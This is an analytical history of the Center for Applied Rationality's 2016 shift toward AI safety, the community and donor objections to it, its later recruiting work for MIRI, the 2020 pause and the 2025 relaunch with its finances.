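The lawyer was also arguing against a more extreme plan than CFAR's. Salamon had already promised to continue the open workshops, partly for their revenue. In 2019, CFAR still described its work in similar terms. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, staff offered to explain why they did a lot of recruiting and education for AI alignment research and "wouldn't be happy doing only that".

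### People who would stay away

People on both sides of the AI question shared a more practical worry, that CFAR would become narrower. A participant who had greatly enjoyed CFAR's May workshop commented under the announcement that they had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. They were wholly in favour of rationality but very sceptical of much of MIRI's work. The reaction they most feared from friends when they mentioned rationalists was "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who didn't help to create it.

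The people who had asked Salamon to keep CFAR neutral for the sake of AI safety had the same worry. One reader of her second post volunteered as an example of the participants those people expected CFAR to lose. The reader didn't think AI safety was important, and was glad CFAR was being explicit about its goals but didn't like the goals.

Another reader asked what would happen to people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of their interest in rationality and later stayed because of existential risk. Someone answered that fewer arrivals would be fine, and arguably an improvement, if CFAR selected more strictly for relevance to AI safety. This answer assumes that CFAR could recognise relevant people in advance. The objectors argued that some of them would arrive with no interest in AI, or with doubts about it, and become relevant later.

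The defenders' favourite success story suggests that the objectors had a case, because it is better evidence for what CFAR had already been doing than for a change. Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, attended CFAR workshops and later helped to found the Future of Life Institute with other alumni. By one commenter's account, the institute could hold its conference in Puerto Rico because CFAR had inspired a large base of volunteers, and the conference led Elon Musk to pledge $10 million to AI safety. These are the commenters' claims, and attending a workshop before founding an institute doesn't prove that the workshop caused it. But if CFAR deserves the credit, it earned that credit while keeping AI out of its main workshops.

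An AI label would also attract some people. When a sceptic asked how anyone would sell rationality training to successful technologists, one person suggested selling them a workshop on thinking rationally about AI risk instead. CFAR was already offering both general and AI-focused workshops and could continue to do so, but a wary participant might still distrust the general ones because of the organisation's stated aim.

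Timothy Chu, commenting in the Arbital discussion that Zolayvar started, also thought the main danger was to the brand, and that the experiment was worth trying. He said that if the AI focus turned out to be toxic, the same people could start a programme under another name, and others might not remember or care who they were. This might limit the damage, but it would break Salamon's rule against doing anything that would work less well if people knew the reasoning behind it.

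### Two organisations

CFAR could have separated the two aims if they conflicted. A commenter with mixed feelings about the announcement suggested that a new organisation should work on better thinking for AI safety while CFAR continued with rationality in general, much as Open Philanthropy split off from GiveWell. Part of the commenter's concern was that outsiders might suspect an AI safety organisation of having an underlying agenda and stay away, even if its staff sincerely pursued rationality for its own sake.

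Salamon replied that the idea was interesting, but she guessed that there wasn't enough money or "staff firepower" to run a good standalone rationality organisation in CFAR's place. She said that CFAR still had an interest in an independent rationality community and should support it, and that Galef's planned spin-off might meet part of the need.

The commenter tentatively guessed that there was enough money and staff for a split, and thought any shortage would disappear within a few years. Splitting would have drawbacks, but they might be smaller if it happened early. The commenter thought the general organisation should keep the CFAR name because the name was worth more to it than to the other organisation.

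Salamon was probably right about the money. CFAR held four main workshops in 2015. Four workshops of 32 people at the early full price of $3,900 would bring in about $500,000 a year if nobody had a scholarship, and food, lodging and salaries would have to come out of that. Open Philanthropy's general grant, which depended partly on CFAR's AI work, came to slightly more per year. A neutral CFAR would have had to replace much of its donor income just as it lost some of its staff.

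The lawyer had also come to believe that teaching AI researchers and developing rationality hindered each other, and wanted the two kept apart. A defender accepted this, but left it to the people who had been happy with the old CFAR to start a neutral organisation if the lack of one worried them enough. The defender thought CFAR would probably help, but admitted to having no good sense of CFAR's own position.

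### Whether AI researchers needed the training

Salamon proposed looking for people who would do more for AI safety if they reasoned better. One sceptic in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* doubted that there were many such people. The sceptic argued that the people most likely to affect AI safety know a lot about AI, and that their success at learning something difficult suggests they already use their intelligence fairly well.

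A defender replied that knowing about AI mostly shows raw intelligence and a certain kind of curiosity, and that plenty of very intelligent people almost never think about their own thinking (metacognition). The defender had learned a lot of mathematics because teachers pushed and the topics were interesting, without ever asking where to direct that curiosity or how to learn faster.

Someone else brought up a story from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Kahneman was leading a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision-making, and he asked everyone to estimate how long it would take. The guesses ranged from about a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight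 years later.

The commenter told the story to show that experts can fail to apply their own expertise. Someone also used it to support the sceptic's side, asking why a class on the planning fallacy would help anyone if a discoverer of the fallacy still falls for it. Another reader answered, correctly, that knowing about an error might make people less prone to it without making them immune. The details of the story suggest a further difficulty. A general habit of thought led Kahneman to ask about other teams, and someone who knew the field answered him, but the team still didn't change its plan.

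The sceptic thought specialist knowledge mattered far more than general thinking skills. If AI safety needed philosophy, the sceptic argued, AI experts should work with philosophers of ethics and mind, as doctors do in medical ethics. The defender suggested that AI researchers might dismiss the danger because admitting it would mean their own work was dangerous. The sceptic could just as easily imagine a safety researcher who exaggerated the danger, because without it they would be "a nobody working on a non-problem".

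Neither side in this exchange had enough evidence. To justify the refocus, CFAR had to show that people who influence AI make reasoning mistakes that affect safety, and that its classes reduce those mistakes. The defender had offered a believable mechanism for the first claim but little support for the second. But the sceptic's joint project with philosophers could not replace training if participants on either side had a motive for reaching the answer they did.

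### Donors who stopped giving

Like the lawyer, another donor had stopped making modest donations. They said they had already held back from giving more because CFAR seemed biased in the causes it pushed. Now that CFAR openly favored a cause, this donor opposed giving it "even 1 cent", but would fund a neutral institute more generously than they had ever funded CFAR. Someone else, commenting on the announcement, suspected that AI safety had been the "endgame all along", to be pursued once CFAR had built up a base of people who liked it.

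The suspicion was partly right about Salamon's motives but wrong about Galef's and Smith's. Nothing in the thread shows that anyone planned to win supporters first and reveal the purpose later.

Defenders often praised CFAR's candour, and even Ozy agreed that if AI safety was already the goal, it was better to admit it. The lawyer appreciated the openness but thought that if all of CFAR's leaders were obsessed with AI risk, they should also have recruited some who weren't. Being open about a bias lets donors and students decide whether to stay, but it doesn't correct the bias, and it may strengthen it if the people who leave are the ones who disagreed.

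Neither donor gave a figure, and both called their donations modest, so the direct cost to CFAR was probably small. At least one other reader of Salamon's second post liked it and intended to keep donating.

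## What happened to CFAR after the refocus

CFAR kept running open workshops after December 2016 and charged the same $3,900 for them until 2020, but its case to donors was now openly about AI. At the end of 2017, Salamon told effective altruists that donating to CFAR was among the best ways to relieve the shortage of talented people working on AI risk. She thought CFAR's impact grew roughly in line with the number of free programmes it could run, because it could aim those at high-impact work on AI, and more donations would pay for more of them. She admitted she had no good way to measure this and expected many people to disagree.

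A workshop that depends on fees has to take people who can pay, whatever causes they care about. CFAR could therefore keep teaching the public on fees while donors paid for the AI programmes, so that it could invite promising computer scientists who would never pay $3,900 for a long weekend.

### From summer fellows to a hiring programme

CFAR says it held about sixty retreats of four days or more between 2012 and 2020. *What's going on at CFAR?* reports roughly 1,900 attendees at CFAR's longer programmes, counting people again each time they returned. The main workshops grew from 25 participants in the early years to 40 once the curriculum was stable.

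A former staff member wrote in 2021 that most of CFAR's effort and teaching from 2015 to 2018 did not go toward finding people for MIRI. A few programmes did, such as the MIRI Summer Fellows, and staff at ordinary workshops looked for guests who might want to get involved. That changed with AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which some CFAR staff started around 2018 as a more or less independent project. It was much like a CFAR workshop, but the guests were computer scientists and the organisers were looking for people who might work on MIRI's projects. MIRI covered the direct expenses and lent researchers to help run it. CFAR contributed more and more effort, until AIRCS was one of the two or three most important things it did.

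In October 2021 a LessWrong commenter guessed that CFAR was about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. The figure is weak evidence because it was a stranger's rough guess, even though Salamon accepted it. Still, it is much closer to the half-and-half split the lawyer described in 2016 than to the full specialisation the lawyer feared.

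The biggest shift in CFAR's programmes seems to have come more than a year after the announcement, through AIRCS, a side project that suited MIRI's need to hire. The refocus probably made AIRCS easier to adopt, since the new mission already covered it. But AIRCS fits awkwardly with Salamon's plan to improve people's thinking without recruiting them to a view, because organisers who are finding staff for MIRI can't easily be indifferent to what participants conclude about MIRI's work.

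### Staff who still disagreed about the aim

Galef left CFAR after a few years, and Smith was off the staff by 2018. In her later accounts, Salamon doesn't blame the refocus for either departure. Her 2022 and 2025 recollections of what CFAR did for the wider public include Galef's book, *The Scout Mindset*, but not Convergence, the spin-off Galef was preparing in 2016.

CFAR found it no easier to agree on its purpose without the two founders who had joined to build a cause-neutral school. An employee who worked there from 2017 to 2021 recalled that staff tried many times to settle the aim properly and "largely failed to converge". Over the years, several employees and workshop staff worked largely or even primarily to raise the sanity waterline, each in their own way.

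CFAR's staff had long been divided. Leah, an instructor for a year in CFAR's early days, remembered that some colleagues worked there because they thought it was the best way they could help reduce extinction risk. That wasn't her reason, and she told people she taught "defensive driving for your brain". Salamon had hoped in 2016 that a simpler mission would prevent misunderstandings like those she'd had with Galef and Smith. The announcement may have made CFAR's mission clearer to donors, but on this evidence it did little to unite the staff.

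The staff faced the same question in public three years later, when Salamon opened a LessWrong thread on 19 December 2019 for staff to take questions about CFAR's work. The thread drew 324 comments, compared with 88 on the 2016 announcement and 38 on the post that followed it.

### Why the workshops stopped

Covid halted most of CFAR's public work in 2020. By the time vaccines arrived, MIRI had ended the research programmes it had been hiring for, and Salamon gave this as the main reason AIRCS did not resume. She was still interested in running similar programmes if other groups would help with expenses or lend researchers.

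She had also changed her mind about CFAR itself, in what she later called "something of an existential crisis". Her explanation is hard to follow, and she has said so. In a footnote to the September 2025 relaunch notice, she wrote that she had become worried about strategies for getting large numbers of people to "sync up" on information, and gave the Democratic Party as an example. She thought such strategies were useless in predictable ways, and that her work for CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI had involved too much of this. She had tried to explain it in two posts in 2022 and was satisfied with neither.

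If she is right about that, CFAR had drifted towards spreading the kind of "spreadable viewpoint" she had been wary of in 2016.

By December 2025, she had turned the change of mind into a rule that an organisation shouldn't rely on anyone bearing a large burden unless that person has grounded reason to think the result will help with something they care about, and some way to check. She illustrated it with chess. When an opponent exploits a mistake, a player who chose their own moves finds out exactly what was wrong with their thinking. They learn less if they keep trying a friend's moves, because they didn't do the reasoning behind them.

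At the old CFAR, many staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and some students adopted unfamiliar mental habits that would supposedly help with AI risk somehow. Neither group could tell whether they were helping. Salamon had come to share something like the lawyer's complaint about measuring progress, and applied it to the staff's lives as well as the teaching. She also wrote, saying she spoke from experience, that students who practise deferring to instructors about strange things to do with their minds may later defer to the leader of a cult.

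CFAR kept operating after the refocus. By 2021 it was paying people by the hour and offering money and the use of its venue to staff and graduates of its instructor training who had a project they badly wanted to do. It also acted as fiscal sponsor, or legal and financial home, for the team that revived LessWrong and started the AI Alignment Forum. That team later planned its own nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure. In autumn 2022 CFAR held four workshops in the Czech Republic. It said they were free because they were experimental and because it wanted to stop treating participants as customers. It then held no main workshop for three years.

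### What Salamon says went wrong

In comments from 2022, Salamon said that CFAR's wish to answer to its paying students looked ironic in hindsight. She saw "some problems" with CFAR helping MIRI and taking money from donors worried about AI while teaching rationality hobbyists who weren't necessarily looking for that. She also said that when staff wrote fundraising posts, they had asked what they could say that would sound good and be true. She thought they should have asked what they were willing to commit to, so that communities CFAR didn't mean to serve could stop putting their hopes in it.

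This admission is more serious than the one about Galef and Smith because it concerns donors and students. It also helps explain the 2016 dispute. People can read a sentence that is true but open to interpretation however suits them, and some of CFAR's donors had evidently read "rationality for everyone" into sentences that didn't promise it.

She added in December 2025 that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. She also said that a significant part of the workshop revenue came from effective altruists, who minded the price less because they saw it as money spent on doing good. CFAR thus depended on interest in AI risk and effective altruism for both donations and workshop revenue, even at workshops whose classes barely mentioned either.

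Salamon also said that she had been frightened about AI all the time and had come to workshops partly to make progress on it. She thought the participants most worth her attention and most worth inviting back were mainly those who might do good AI safety work, meaning people with mathematical or programming ability and a style of thinking close to MIRI's. She was next most interested in people who might donate, organise alumni or spread the culture. Someone who was good at making things, or who did research in a way CFAR's staff didn't know, might have broadened her outlook, but she was "too tired to really see or care". She thinks she and other leaders passed these tastes on to the alumni, and that the community narrowed as a result.

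The critics of 2016 had predicted much of this, but Salamon doesn't treat December 2016 as a turning point. She attributes the faults to the old workshops in general, and she dates the old CFAR from 2012 to 2020. On her account, the critics identified the faults correctly but noticed them late. The refocus may have made the narrowing worse, but nothing she has written separates its effect from those of fear, tiredness and donors who wanted recruits. She was also raising money for a new CFAR when she described the old one, which gave her some reason to contrast them sharply.

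There is much less sign of the distortion that Ozy warned about, where a school drops a class because it makes students doubt the cause. The relaunched workshops, which have no AI mission, keep almost all of the best-known old classes. One technique they leave out is Internal Double Crux, a way of settling a disagreement between two parts of oneself. CFAR had stopped teaching it at main workshops shortly before the pause, and Salamon now thinks it often does harm, for reasons unrelated to AI. If the focus on AI had badly distorted the curriculum, she would presumably have dropped more of it. This is only moderate evidence, though, because a class that CFAR never developed would leave no trace.

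Another of her admissions is very hard to reconcile with her 2016 test of openness, that CFAR's plans should still work when people knew the reasoning. In 2025 she recalled that whenever someone publicly proposed a better plan for CFAR, she felt she had to change course, refute them, or keep such criticism from recurring, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked. She said that from 2014 to 2020, both before and after she set out the test, she would "freak out" at serious public doubts because she believed, accurately in her view, that many staff would lose their morale.

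### The new workshops

CFAR (2025) describes itself as active from 2012 to 2020 and then "pretty quiet until mid-2025". In September 2025 it announced two pilot workshops and asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, since it no longer wanted to look like the one official centre. Workshop fees ran from $2,000 for people under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year to $5,000 for those earning over $170,000. The 2012 price of $3,900 was worth about $5,500 in 2025 money, so even the top rate was slightly lower in real terms. Participants could ask for a refund if, two weeks after getting home, they thought the workshop hadn't been worth it.

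The first pilot took place in California from 5 to 9 November 2025. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* calls it the first main workshop since 2022. About two-thirds of the material was old and the rest new, mostly on what Salamon calls "who-ness". She has no technical definition of this, but it covers pride, authorship and the energy people put into work they feel is theirs. She says, for example, that people often gain energy for a project when someone notices a detail they took trouble over. The new classes included one on pride and one drawn from Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. In a third class, participants noticed the shortcuts they were using to judge one another, then checked those judgments by talking to each other.

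All instructors and curriculum developers now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them, and that people who don't depend on CFAR for their living or sense of purpose can discuss more freely whether it should close. Jack Carroll, an instructor at both the old and new workshops, had told her that a new workshop was the first where they had liked the participants instead of "feeling at war". Carroll later called that an exaggeration, but said they had felt pressure to represent CFAR and its skills, and had spent as much time as possible hiding when not in class. In November, Carroll no longer felt they were selling anything.

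CFAR's purpose has changed as well. Salamon wrote that it no longer chooses its work to serve its 2016 mission of AI safety, whether by recruiting people to the field or by persuading them to support better AI policy. It also has no active effort to raise the sanity waterline, the mission many critics wanted back. It is now a meeting place for people who enjoy thinking about how minds work. Salamon wrote that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety". The closest she came to an AI purpose was to say she hoped, and only hoped, that students who trust their own judgment might make the rationalist community less inclined to help AI companies.

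It will be harder to tell whether this version works. Salamon said the community traditionally tested a technique by whether it helped people form accurate beliefs and reach their stated goals. CFAR still looks at accurate beliefs, but has replaced the second criterion with people's pride, morale and sense of being a whole self. She expected to need another six months to explain this clearly. One participant wrote in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* that much of the benefit came from the instructors and the more experienced guests, but that the trip might still have been a net loss after counting the flights from Australia, depending on the value of the time.

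Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, opposed the relaunch. He had been its curriculum director for much of that time and had written its handbook. In a comment on the September announcement, he wrote that he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He argued that people at a retreat like this are vulnerable because they spend days questioning their goals and habits among strangers and under instructors with higher status. He did not trust some of the staff to take proper care of them. In his experience, certain staff had agendas, often undisclosed, that could come ahead of a participant's interests, although he thought this had not been a problem for at least 95 percent of participants.

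Sabien chose not to give details, and a reader fairly objected that nobody can answer a charge without them. Outsiders can't judge his warning about particular people, but his general point about agendas partly overlaps with what Salamon wrote three months later about why she had wanted some guests at the workshops. Another commenter, who had benefited from the old CFAR, said its events had also fairly often damaged people's thinking, because CFAR didn't treat newcomers enough as authors of the group's story. Salamon reported Sabien's opposition in her fundraising post, along with quieter doubts from old friends and colleagues. She said a sizable majority of the people she had heard from were enthusiastic.

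### Paying for it

The November workshop lost about $28,400. Salamon said that a workshop with 25 people paying full price would have made a profit, but one with fewer people or more financial aid could lose money. CFAR planned four main workshops for 2026 and expected to lose about $130,600 on them. That is four times November's loss plus about $17,000, presumably for hiring a venue for the January workshop in Austin, Texas.

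CFAR also expected to spend $72,000 on administration and $25,000 on developing classes. It expected its venue in Bodega Bay, California, to cost about $285,000 to run and to bring in about $200,000 from outside bookings. It put the net cost at $20,000 to $50,000 because it also counted what it would save by holding its own programmes there. CFAR had about $129,000 and thought it needed roughly $200,000 more in donations to get comfortably to the end of 2026. Salamon expected some of that to come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, so she set a basic fundraising target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000.

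She hoped for donors whom CFAR had helped personally or who were rooting for the experiment, and was wary of effective altruists looking for a proven way to save lives with their money. If CFAR couldn't survive on these terms, she planned to close it rather than return to the old ones. CFAR still had some funding from its old circles, however. It reported receiving $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and $166,000 from a private donor. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's 2016 general grant had been worth more than $500,000 a year.

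The fundraiser fell short of its goal. CFAR held the January workshop anyway, but the next one wasn't until 30 September, so it probably ran fewer than the four it had planned for the year. CFAR advertised the autumn workshop as a "mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists". Salamon thought the old CFAR had taught such people without always telling them about its other aims. On 3 December 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 23 to 27 March.
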